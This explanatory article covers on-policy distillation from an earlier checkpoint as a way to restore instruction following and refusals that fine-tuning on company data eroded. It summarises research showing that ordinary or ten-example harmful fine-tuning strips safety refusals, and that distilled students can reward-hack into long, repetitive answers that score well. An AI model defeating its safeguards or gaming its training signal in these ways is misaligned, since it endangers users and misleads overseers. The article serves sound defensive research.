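# On-policy distillation for restoring behaviors lost during further fine-tuning

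## How further training erodes what a chat model has learned

On-policy distillation trains one language model, the student, with the help of another, the teacher, whose weights are frozen. The student writes an answer, the teacher assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in it, and the update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The teacher is usually a stronger model with skills the student lacks. It can also be an older copy of the student, from before further training weakened some behavior, and distillation is then used to restore that behavior. The behaviors to be restored are mainly following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

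A model can need such a repair because of the order in which it is trained. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, distinguishes three stages. Pre-training on a huge body of general text gives the model language and broad knowledge. Mid-training continues on a large body of domain text, such as code, medical databases or company documents. Post-training then shapes behavior, such as following instructions or holding a conversation. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to predict the tokens of fixed example answers, such as a good summary that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the model writes its own answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In the 2026 Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Nathan Lambert and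 Timbers trace how the recipe has changed. The open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 put direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, between SFT and reinforcement learning. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialists and distill them into one model.

A company that adopts a finished chat model wants an assistant that knows its products and procedures, but pre-training did not include its internal documents. It may also want a small model that runs on its own servers, for privacy and cost. So it trains the finished model on its own text. Thinking Machines did this with its company documents, and the model became worse at following instructions. The model now trains on domain text after it has learned how to behave, which reverses the order the laboratory used. Few companies can run post-training again, since it often depends on proprietary data and reward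 models.

Teams that fine-tune a chat model still have the checkpoint they started from. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in its training. An insurer that downloads a chat model and trains it for a week on its claims manuals has two checkpoints, the download and the trained model. The earlier one still shows the behavior that the later one has lost.

### Catastrophic forgetting

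Each update in SFT or mid-training shifts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the current batch of training text. The same weights also produce the answers to every other prompt, but the loss doesn't measure those answers. A model learning claims procedures from manuals can therefore change how it handles a request for a French poem, even though the manuals contain no poems or French. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

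Researchers observed this kind of forgetting before language models existed. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 addition facts involving the number one, then on 17 involving the number two. After one round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. Changing the network's size or its learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) did not prevent this. Ratcliff reported similar failures in 1990, including in larger networks. The networks forgot because they learned the material in sequence. When a network was trained on old and new material together, it retained both, and by 1995 Robins was proposing rehearsal of old material as a remedy.

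Small transformers, the kind of network behind today's chat models, behave much the same way. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) define forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data. They trained a model with two million weights on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting digits and modular addition, and its accuracy on each old task collapsed as it learned the next. Forgetting depends partly on how much spare capacity a model has. A tiny model already trained on 17,000 tokens of text per weight could improve its Spanish only by losing English, even with a penalty for drifting, while one trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve without that loss. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting but required many more training steps.

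Further training does not always cause severe forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 combinations of model and training, counting the questions that a model got right before a training stage and wrong after it. After correcting for lucky guesses, it found mostly low to moderate forgetting in widely used pipelines, far less than the older literature would suggest. But these were multiple-choice questions testing knowledge and reasoning. Reading the errors by hand also revealed weaker adherence to formats and constraints in models with extra domain training. For example, a coding model might answer a question about a US president and then start writing code.

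Behavior, then, can go while knowledge stays, and a test of knowledge will miss it.

### What happens to instruction following

The common test for instruction following is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Its 541 prompts use 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas, replying in JSON or ending with an exact phrase. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) counts 305 prompts with one instruction, 179 with two and 57 with three.

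The program marks each instruction as a pass or a fail, and the benchmark turns these results into four scores. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt only if the answer satisfies every instruction in it, while instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately. Each has a strict and a loose version. The loose version also checks the answer with its asterisks, first line or last line removed, so that an opening like "Sure, here it is" does not make an otherwise correct answer fail. The same GPT-4 answers scored 76.89% on strict prompt-level accuracy and 85.37% on loose instruction-level accuracy, so an IFEval figure is uncertain by several points if the variant isn't given.

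The loss can be severe. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) trained three small chat models on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs about new facts in each of two domains. One model, SmolLM3-3B, learned a good share of the biomedical facts, but its IFEval score fell from 71% to 9%. Across the six combinations of model and domain, the average drop was 45 points on IFEval and 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored by the probability of each option.

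Asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the original model wrote 155 words, all in lowercase. After the training, it wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which breaks the lowercase instruction with its capital P. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, against about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions, and the trained models used the same short style for everything. Their median reply to an IFEval prompt fell from 190 words to 20. Pass rates fell by 11 points on instructions about length, but by 55 or more on instructions about structure or specific content.

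IFEval has obvious gaps. One of its sample prompts requires an answer of less than 487 words about who built the first artificial ice rink, and the program checks the word count but not the name. According to the benchmark comparison in *LIFT* (2026), IFEval's constraints apply to the answer as a whole, and none tests what the answer has to cover. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of building a company's self-hosted model, describes such prompts as synthetic, mostly English and unlike deployed traffic. The team wrote its own version from real requests. A high score can also reflect practice on the test's own types of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models overfit to a small set of these types, and acknowledges that many constraints from real users are hard to check automatically.

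### What happens to refusals

Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate. They send a model a fixed list of harmful requests, have a second model judge each reply, and calculate the share judged harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) introduced one widely used list, HEx-PHI, which has 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited.

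Their paper was the first well-known demonstration that harmless training weakens refusals. It is better known for an attack in which training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer most of the harmful requests on the list. But Qi and his co-authors also trained models on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and answers that were not designed to weaken refusals. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only replies rated 5 counted as harmful. After one pass over Alpaca, the share of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly did somewhat less damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that refusals weaken substantially even after training on grade-school math problems, though less than after training on harmful data.

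Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more severe loss in a more recent paper, *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They used DPO to train the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 until it gave no harmful answers on HEx-PHI, then trained it on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 66.96%. With 5,000 examples it reached 67.88%, so nearly all of the damage came from the first hundred, which amount to 25 weight updates under the paper's standard settings.

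One existing explanation is that safety training erodes because of a few outliers, harmless examples whose updates happen to push against it. Guo and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama that had learned refusal through SFT. Even when they fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with the safety training, attack success ended between 53% and 71%. They propose instead that safety training leaves the model's pre-trained knowledge of harmful things intact and teaches the last layers of the network to turn a recognized harmful request into a refusal. That link is narrow and close to the output, where a little generic drift can break it. In their measurements, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples made refusal about 11 times more sensitive to small weight changes in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions.

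The supporting evidence varies in strength. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but that layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next token, so a large effect was almost guaranteed. The refusal signal that persisted through the damaged model's middle and late layers is better evidence, although a stronger signal toward compliance now overtook it there. Making one damaged model begin its replies with a phrase like "I'm sorry" also cut the success rate of attacks on it from 59.6% to 2.1% without retraining, which would be unlikely if the model had lost the ability to recognize harmful requests.

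The headline number is also partly due to aggressive training settings. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches do more harm, and the Guo experiments used a higher rate, a smaller batch and five passes over the data where Qi's main runs made one. General knowledge suffered as well. The standard Llama 3.1 chat model fell from 69% to 55% on MMLU after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, barely above guessing on a test with four options. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, did much less damage with 100 examples, leaving attack success on the Llama models between 2% and 25%, but this rose to between 31% and 59% with 5,000. The tests covered only models of seven and eight billion weights. Harmless data clearly can undo refusals, but the size of the effect in practice depends heavily on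 the training method and settings.

Qi's 16% and Guo's 67% should not be compared directly, because Qi counted only replies that received the top harm score from GPT-4, while Guo counted every reply that GPT-4o mini judged unsafe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for similar reasons. Before-and-after comparisons within one study are safer if the prompts and the judge stay the same.

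The rate also doesn't show whether a model refuses harmless requests. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%, so *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) separately checks for refusals on 300 harmless requests. Small test sets also make the rate less precise. Zero harmful answers out of 330 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. And a model that refuses a request may still answer it when it is reworded, a problem that *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes in earlier work.

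### Three responses

A company can prevent its assistant from losing learned behaviors during further training, repair the model afterwards, or combine the weights of two checkpoints.

Repairing the model takes a recovery stage, a separate round of training meant only to bring back the lost behavior. With on-policy distillation, the insurer's updated assistant would be the student and the original download the teacher. During training, the student answers a prompt such as "write a letter in lowercase", and this sampled answer is called a rollout. Training is on-policy if it uses the rollout right away, and off-policy if it uses a letter written by another model or by the student many updates ago.

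Work in this area often measures the gap between student and teacher with reverse KL or forward KL. Reverse KL averages over the tokens the student writes, so it penalizes a curt one-line reply that the teacher would be unlikely to write. Forward KL averages over the teacher's tokens, so it penalizes the student for giving too little probability to the full letter the teacher would have written. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, often shortened to MOPD, sends each kind of prompt to its own teacher. Coding questions might go to a coding specialist, and harmful requests to the earlier checkpoint. "Self-distillation" covers any distillation between versions of one model, whether on-policy or off-policy. Shi and colleagues point out that two quite different methods share the abbreviation SDFT. In one, the original model rewrites the example answers before training starts, and in the other,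 the student trains on its own responses.

Preventive methods are used while the new training is still running. The main one is replay, which mixes old prompts or old data into the new material. The insurer, for example, might add a general chat request for every page of the claims manual. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes another method, a fixed penalty for drifting from the original model, as the most common way to protect safety training.

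Weight merging combines checkpoints arithmetically, without further training. The simplest method averages each weight in the insurer's new model with the corresponding weight in the original downloaded model.

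## How an earlier checkpoint grades the text of its successor, token by token

To repair its assistant by on-policy distillation, the insurer needs the model it originally downloaded, the retrained model and a list of prompts. Nobody has to write example answers or train a separate model to score the retrained model's answers.

### The training loop

The student, which is the retrained model, answers a batch of prompts, and the software records the probability the student gave each token it wrote. The teacher, which is the model as originally downloaded, then computes its own probability for each of those tokens. This takes one forward pass per answer, because a model can process every position of an existing text at once. Generating an answer is slower because each new token needs its own pass.

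Subtracting one log-probability from the other gives the token's advantage, the number that steers the update:

$$A_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student wrote before it. The teacher's probability is $q$ and the student's is $p$. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, and a negative one makes it less likely. The updated student then writes fresh answers, and the cycle repeats:

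```
teacher = earlier checkpoint, frozen
student = current model

repeat:
    answers = student.sample(next batch of prompts)
    for each token in each answer:
        advantage = log p_teacher(token) - log p_student(token)
    adjust student to increase the sum of
        advantage * log p_student(token)     # advantage held constant
```

GLM-5's developers, who work on an open Chinese model, compute the advantage the same way. Thinking Machines built its version on an ordinary reinforcement learning script. Such scripts often penalize the model being trained for drifting from a reference model, and in those that do, replacing the reference model with the teacher takes a one-line change.

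Averaged over the tokens the student might write at one position, the advantage equals minus the reverse KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and is zero only when the two models agree on all of them. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loop uses only the one token the student sampled instead of computing the full sum, which gives the right value on average. The reason given in *Muted Distillation* (2026) is that the comparison over the full vocabulary does not fit in memory during the backward pass, the step that computes the weight changes.

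The subtraction makes sense only if both models split text into the same tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that even with a shared tokenizer, two models with different chat templates (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's) can produce misaligned sequences, and that the software then compares the wrong positions without raising an error. An earlier checkpoint normally has the same tokenizer and template as its successor, unless the company changed the template during the new training.

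### One token position, worked through

Suppose a user asks the insurer's assistant for a letter entirely in lowercase. For simplicity, assume the letter can open only with "Please", "dear" or "hi". After its training on claims manuals, the assistant opens with "Please" 60% of the time and with each of the other two 20% of the time. Before that training, the model the insurer downloaded favored "dear".

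| Opening token | Student | Teacher | Advantage | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please" | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | −0.45 |
| "dear" | 0.20 | 0.70 | +1.25 | +0.38 |
| "hi" | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.29 | +0.07 |

The reverse KL is 0.6 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 0.29 = 0.64 nats. The last column shows the average change in each token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, before multiplying by the learning rate. "Please" goes down and "dear" goes up, as they should. But "hi" also goes up, although its advantage is negative and the student uses it more than the teacher does.

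The derivation in *LEAF-OPD* (2026) explains why. For reverse KL, the expected push on a token's logit is

$$p(v)\,\bigl[A(v) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\bigr]$$

The average advantage here is −0.64, the negative of the KL, so adding the KL to a token's advantage gives its difference from the average. The advantage of "hi" is −0.29, which is above average, so its probability rises.

The average increase in "hi" comes from the samples where the student writes "Please". These samples lower "Please" and raise "dear" and "hi" by 0.28 each. The two rise equally because the student currently gives them equal probability, and the teacher's strong preference for "dear" does not affect the split. The update lowers "hi" by 0.25 when the student writes "dear" and by 0.23 when it writes "hi". Weighted by how often the student writes each token, the average change in "hi" is a gain of 0.07.

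When only the sampled token is scored, a negative advantage suppresses that token without specifying a replacement. Zhang (2026) describes this as a general weakness of such scoring in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*. It matters because advantages are usually negative. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) plotted the sampled tokens at the start of a mathematics run, and most had negative advantages.

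Further training corrects the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, one average step moves the three probabilities to about 0.584, 0.211 and 0.205. As the probability of "Please" keeps falling, the average advantage rises toward zero. The advantage of "hi" then drops below the average, and its probability moves back toward 0.15.

### Why the update ignores later tokens

A letter that opens with "Please" will probably continue with ordinary capitalization, so the opening affects the quality of everything after it. To lower the reverse KL of whole answers, the update for each token would also have to count the advantages of all later tokens. A discount factor between 0 and 1 controls how much they count. At 1 they count in full, and at 0 the update for "Please" uses only that token's own advantage.

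Thinking Machines uses a discount factor of zero. It considers a positive factor more correct mathematically but saw no improvement from one in practice. Fu and colleagues supply a reason, which is that counting later tokens makes the updates noisier. Under their assumptions, the worst-case variance of the update grows with the square of the answer's length when the discount factor is zero, and with the fourth power when later tokens count in full. In their toy experiment, higher discount factors generally made the updates noisier, and with a factor of 1 the policy drifted instead of moving steadily toward its target.

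The drawback of the zero-discount update is bias. Zhang points out that the update is accurate for each position taken separately, but that it generally points in a somewhat different direction from the update that would best match whole answers.

Thinking Machines illustrates these grades with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding tokens.

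### Tokens the student never writes

The loop can grade only tokens that appear in the student's answers. Suppose training on the claims manuals had reduced the student's chance of opening with "dear" to one in a million, while the teacher still gave it 0.7. At Thinking Machines' default of 256 sampled answers per update, "dear" would open an answer about once in 3,900 updates, and the laboratory's own mathematics run lasted about 150 updates. The token's advantage would be large, around +13.5, but the expected push on its logit would be only about 0.000015, because the formula multiplies everything by the student's probability.

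Forward KL has no such blind spot. It weights each token by the teacher's probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

With forward KL, the push on a logit is the teacher's probability minus the student's. For the vanished "dear" that is 0.7, nearly 50,000 times the push from reverse KL. In the earlier example, forward KL would lower "hi" from the first step. However, it requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student didn't write, or text written by the teacher. The usual way to apply forward KL is SFT on teacher-written answers. Thinking Machines describes SFT as making new tokens possible and reverse KL as then selecting among them.

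The two measures also differ in how much variety they preserve. If the teacher splits its probability evenly between two openings and the student keeps only one, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that forward KL raised the student's entropy (the spread of its probabilities over possible next tokens) and reverse KL lowered it with every teacher tested. Training on the student's own text rather than fixed text also raised entropy, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of choosing between the two KLs. A student repaired with reverse KL may therefore write good letters that resemble one another more than the original model's did.

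Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) prove in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that a learner can need many more answers if it sees the teacher's probability only for the tokens the learner chose, rather than the teacher's whole distribution. The factor can grow with the number of available tokens. Under the same assumptions, learning from teacher-written text avoids this increase, because the text shows what the teacher would choose. These are worst-case results, so they don't predict how an ordinary run will go.

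A compromise is to compare the models on a short list of tokens at each position. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used the student's *k* most likely tokens. With *k* at 1, training was unstable because small changes in the student kept changing which token ranked first. Raising *k* above 4 barely improved accuracy, though training was smoother at 16 or 64. Scoring only the sampled token worked about as well, since sampling covers all the likely tokens over time. But a list of the student's most likely tokens can't include a token to which the student now gives almost no probability.

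Fu and colleagues took the list of tokens from the teacher instead. On five mathematics tests, the average score was 36.4% with sampled tokens and 41.7% with the teacher's list. Much of that difference arose because the two models split certain special markers into different pieces, which led the teacher to penalize harmless text. Once the software skipped those markers, the scores were 40.7% with sampled tokens and 41.5% with the teacher's list. A checkpoint and its direct successor should rarely have this problem. The teacher's list doesn't remove the blind spot entirely, because Fu and colleagues still used reverse KL on it, which gives little weight to a token that remains rare for the student compared with the rest of the list.

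This matters more for a repair when the new training has removed more of the old behavior. The Llama model that Guo and colleagues damaged with 100 harmless examples still gave safe replies to about a third of the harmful requests, so its rollouts would probably include refusals to reinforce. If the old behavior no longer appeared in the samples, the model would first need some examples written by the teacher.

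### How much each answer teaches

Reinforcement learning usually gives one reward per answer. If a 300-token letter fails a lowercase check, the reward doesn't show where the model went wrong. Distillation gives the same letter 300 advantages, one per token. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as providing a fixed number of bits of information per answer, and distillation as providing a number that grows with the answer's length. Training can also use unfinished answers, since the teacher can grade the early tokens without the rest of the answer.

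The laboratory trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model with eight billion weights, on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Reinforcement learning had taken 70 updates. Distillation matched the teacher in fewer than 10, and the laboratory put the total saving in computation at 50 to 100 times. The comparison favors distillation because reinforcement learning had to find a good strategy, while distillation only had to copy it. But a company repairing a chat model also only needs to copy, because the original developer has already trained the behaviors the company wants to restore.

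As an answer gets longer, the student's text drifts away from anything the teacher would have written, and the teacher's probabilities become less reliable as a guide. Li and colleagues tested this by letting the teacher take over the student's solutions partway through. Taking over after 1,000 tokens raised accuracy by 37 percentage points, but taking over after 16,000 raised it by only 2. Training worked best with limits of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens per answer. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, it became unstable late in the run, and at 15,000 the instability started at the ends of answers and spread backward. A letter or a refusal is far shorter than that, but a model that writes out long reasoning before it replies could still run into the problem.

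### Is reverse KL "unhackable"?

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to earn a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, which researchers call reward hacking. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" in the sense that a low value always means the behavior is likely under the teacher model, and therefore desirable by the teacher's standard.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found a case that fits the usual description of hacking. They trained a small base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematics with a larger chat model, Qwen3-4B, as teacher. The loss fell smoothly and the advantage converged, as in a successful run. But by the end, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens and 38% contained severe repetition, compared with 2.1% and 0% for the teacher. Accuracy rose only from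 0.2% to 5.4%.

Before training the student, Cui and colleagues collected its answers and sorted them into ten groups by average advantage. The group with the highest advantages had almost no correct answers and contained more overlong, repetitive ones than the other groups. Repetition scores well because once a sentence has appeared several times, any language model gives a high probability to its appearing again. Fu and colleagues show an example in which the student is stuck in a loop and the teacher's predictions agree with the student's on nearly every repeated token.

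If reverse KL reaches zero at every position the student visits, the student writes what the teacher would write, and the teacher would rarely enter a loop. Until then, a low average reverse KL doesn't reliably prevent loops, because an average over 8,000 positions can be low while the student and teacher still differ greatly at the few positions where a loop begins. With a discount factor of zero, training also doesn't penalize the tokens that lead into the loop for what follows.

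A second kind of hacking comes from the teacher's own flaws. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (2025) found that a student can match an imperfect teacher more closely while moving away from the ideal the teacher was meant to match. This happened when the student trained on a fixed set of answers. Generating new answers during training largely prevented it, which favors the on-policy loop. Teacher hacking is less of a concern when restoring lost behavior, because the aim is to recover the earlier checkpoint's behavior, including its faults.

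Cui and colleagues tried two remedies for the collapse. Ignoring every answer that hit the length limit raised average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the answers still contributed to training. Starting from a student that had already gone through SFT avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%. That student rarely produced long, repetitive answers, so training had few to amplify.

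The student that collapsed was a base model that had not been trained to hold a conversation, so it doesn't represent a fine-tuned assistant well. In the same study, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned from JustRL-1.5B, a version of itself trained further with reinforcement learning. The student's score rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%, with no severe repetition.

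Even then, Cui and colleagues found that the original student could already solve every problem the trained student could, when they drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from it and checked the doubtful ones by hand. Distillation raised the success rate on about nine in ten of the solvable problems. That is a limitation if the goal is new ability, but it is close to what the insurer wants from a repair, provided the assistant can still produce the old behavior at all.

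### Whether an ancestor makes a good teacher

A high-scoring teacher can still fail to improve its student. Li and colleagues conclude from a series of mathematics experiments that distillation succeeds only if the two models have compatible "thinking patterns" and the teacher offers something the student hasn't already learned in its own training.

One measure of compatibility is overlap, the share of tokens that appear on both models' lists of likely next tokens. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned less from the chat model Qwen3-4B than from a teacher made by applying reinforcement learning to a larger base model, although the two teachers had broadly similar scores. The more effective teacher had higher overlap with the student at the start. In a successful run with a different pair of models, overlap rose from 72% to 91%, and training only on the shared tokens worked as well as training on the student's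 full list.

The evidence for the other condition comes from model families. The seven-billion-parameter version of the small DeepSeek model scores well above the small one, but the small model improved little with it as a teacher, apparently because both had been trained on the same data with the same recipe. After further reinforcement learning, the larger model became a much better teacher.

An ancestor is probably a compatible teacher because it has the same architecture as the student and usually the same tokenizer, and their weights were once identical. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide indirect support in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*. They compared larger teachers with teachers made by training the student further with reinforcement learning. After 200 updates, the loss had fallen by 25.1% on average with the larger teachers and by 96.2% with the student's descendants.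 They also prove, for an idealized version of training, that a student can recover most of the behavior of a sufficiently close teacher that shares its architecture. The proof doesn't depend on how the teacher was made, so it covers ancestors as well as descendants.

A company can't take for granted that the teacher and student will be close. In that study, the weight difference between teacher and student was only 0.03% to 0.5% of the size of the weights. Long training on company documents might move a model farther, and the guarantee weakens with distance.

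The condition that the teacher must have something to offer looks harder to meet, because an ancestor has seen nothing that its successor hasn't. But an experiment by Li and colleagues shows that this condition applies to improving a student, and that a teacher can change a student greatly without meeting it. They took JustRL-1.5B, which had received extra reinforcement learning, and distilled it toward the DeepSeek model from which it came. Its mathematics scores fell almost exactly to the ancestor's level, erasing the gains from reinforcement learning. Using the seven-billion-weight relative as the teacher had the same effect, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

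The run used an earlier checkpoint as the teacher and transferred its behavior completely. For the insurer, an earlier checkpoint can help wherever the new training did harm, as with the lowercase letter, but the same loop will also undo what the new training improved. For example, when asked about a claims procedure that changed last year, the model the insurer originally downloaded gives a low probability to the correct new answer, so every token of that answer is liable to receive a negative advantage.

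## The case for repairing the model after the new training

The insurer can avoid much of this conflict by choosing prompts that don't involve the changed claims procedure. During the repair, the retrained assistant would answer only requests for letters, summaries and general advice, so it would never describe the new procedure, and the tokens for it would receive no negative advantages.

Advocates of repair treat learning and restoring as separate jobs. A company first trains on its new material for as long as necessary, accepting that some older behavior will suffer. It then runs a short recovery stage with the earlier checkpoint as teacher. Thinking Machines makes the fullest case for this order. A company that builds on an open model seldom has the data or reward models used in the model's original post-training, but it can use the downloaded weights instead. In that sense, Thinking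 Machines argues, any instruction-tuned model with open weights can serve as a reward model.

The e-commerce search model in *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) lost general skills such as instruction following and coherent dialogue during domain training, even though its developers had mixed in a general language task. They could not replay the original pre-training data because it is proprietary, so they used the original base model as the teacher for on-policy distillation.

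*OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation model built from Qwen3. In distillation, the original Qwen3 was the teacher and the recommendation model was the student, with 200,000 general questions as prompts. The student also had tokens that stand for recommended items, and their probability could gradually rise during distillation until training collapsed. The developers therefore let the student use its full vocabulary on general prompts, so that the loss could penalize any item token in an ordinary answer.

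Repair also lets a company test the trained model first, then pick prompts for whatever behaviors have deteriorated. To prevent the damage instead, the company would have to decide before training which behaviors to protect.

### The company-documents experiment

Thinking Machines wanted an internal assistant that knew the company's documents and still behaved like an assistant. It started from Qwen3-8B, the chat version of the base model in its mathematics run, and tested the model on questions about the documents and on IFEval. It expected instruction following to be fragile because Qwen3-8B had learned it through reinforcement learning, which earlier research had found changes only small parts of a network.

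| Model | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The chat data in the third row was already a serious attempt to prevent the loss of chat ability. The laboratory had no access to Qwen3's pre-training text, so it had the original Qwen3-8B answer prompts from Tülu 3, a broad collection of chat and instruction requests. These answers preserved chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B did.

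The laboratory then varied the mix of documents and chat data. The model learned more when the share of documents was larger, and it kept most of its instruction following when chat data made up at least 30% of the mix. But no mix preserved the original instruction-following score of 85%, and even training on chat data alone lowered it.

IFEval scores fell during training with every mix. As the learning rate declined steadily toward zero, the score stopped falling and began to rise, but it never fully recovered. Longer training on the documents would therefore have made the model lose more of its earlier behavior. The laboratory also tried LoRA, but that model learned less about the company and still lost some of its earlier behavior.

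For the repair, the 70% model was the student and the original Qwen3-8B was the teacher. The prompts again came from Tülu 3 and were unrelated to the company. Each update used 64 prompts with four answers per prompt. IFEval rose from 79% to 83%, restoring four of the six points the 70% model had lost.

The score on company questions also rose, from 36% to 41%. The teacher could answer only 18% of those questions, so it is unlikely to have supplied the missing facts, and the student probably became better at expressing what it had already learned. Thinking Machines describes positive transfer between chat ability and knowledge, and it observed that training on raw documents harms performance even on question answering.

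So a recovery stage can restore an old behavior without losing the new knowledge. But in this experiment, the chat data prevented most of the damage. Training on documents alone lowered the IFEval score by 40 points. Mixing in chat data reduced the drop to six points, and distillation then recovered four of those.

The post doesn't report repairing the 45% model. That repair would be the most important test of the case for unrestricted training, because this model had the best knowledge score and the worst behavior. It still passed nearly half of IFEval, so its rollouts would have contained some good answers to reinforce. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives some indirect reason for optimism, because it found that a recovery stage still helps a lot after scarce replay but adds little after sufficient replay.

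The four-point gain is also small for a test of this size. If the score counts whole prompts, a score near 80% on 541 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Part of the gain could therefore be noise, as could the remaining two-point gap to the original model. The post gives one set of figures, for one model and one company's documents.

### Alternating between learning and repair

Company documents change, so an assistant will need more than one round of training. Thinking Machines proposes alternating between fine-tuning on new data and distillation to recover lost behavior. It cites an earlier reinforcement learning method, *Phasic Policy Gradient*, that also trains in alternating phases. The insurer might train on its new manuals every spring and then repair the model before releasing it.

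The experiment covered only one such cycle. In a second cycle, the teacher could be either the original download or the repaired model. The repaired model has learned the first year's manuals, which the original was not trained on, but it follows instructions slightly less well. If each repaired model taught the next and every cycle permanently lost two IFEval points, five cycles would add up to a loss of ten points.

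Using both teachers would avoid that. The original model could grade answers to general requests, and the latest repaired model could grade answers about older claims procedures. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* describes a related plan, in which every round of training ends with a recovery stage and the previous repaired model teaches the earlier domains. It found no other work on language models that ends each round this way. The proposal is plausible, but the evidence from Thinking Machines covers only the first repair.

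### Repair stages in the training of large models

Developers of large models face a similar problem in post-training, where they run several stages of reinforcement learning in sequence and each stage can erode what the model learned in earlier ones. Unlike the insurer, they have every intermediate checkpoint and the prompts used to train it.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a 744-billion-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes the most direct use of those checkpoints. The model goes through SFT and then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agentic tasks such as coding and search, and for general use. In a final stage called on-policy cross-stage distillation, the last checkpoints of earlier stages serve as its teachers. Each teacher's prompts come from its own reinforcement learning data, and the developers mix these sets in unspecified proportions.

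The distillation stage is simpler to run than the reinforcement learning before it. The GLM-5 team's usual reinforcement learning method samples several answers to each prompt and compares their scores. Distillation doesn't need this comparison, so the team samples one answer per prompt and uses 1,024 answers in each update.

The teachers include the checkpoint from general reinforcement learning. If the student starts from that same checkpoint, as the order of the stages suggests, the two models initially assign the same probability to every token, so the advantages from this teacher are zero. As the other teachers pull the student toward older skills, this one would pull it back toward the behavior it learned most recently.

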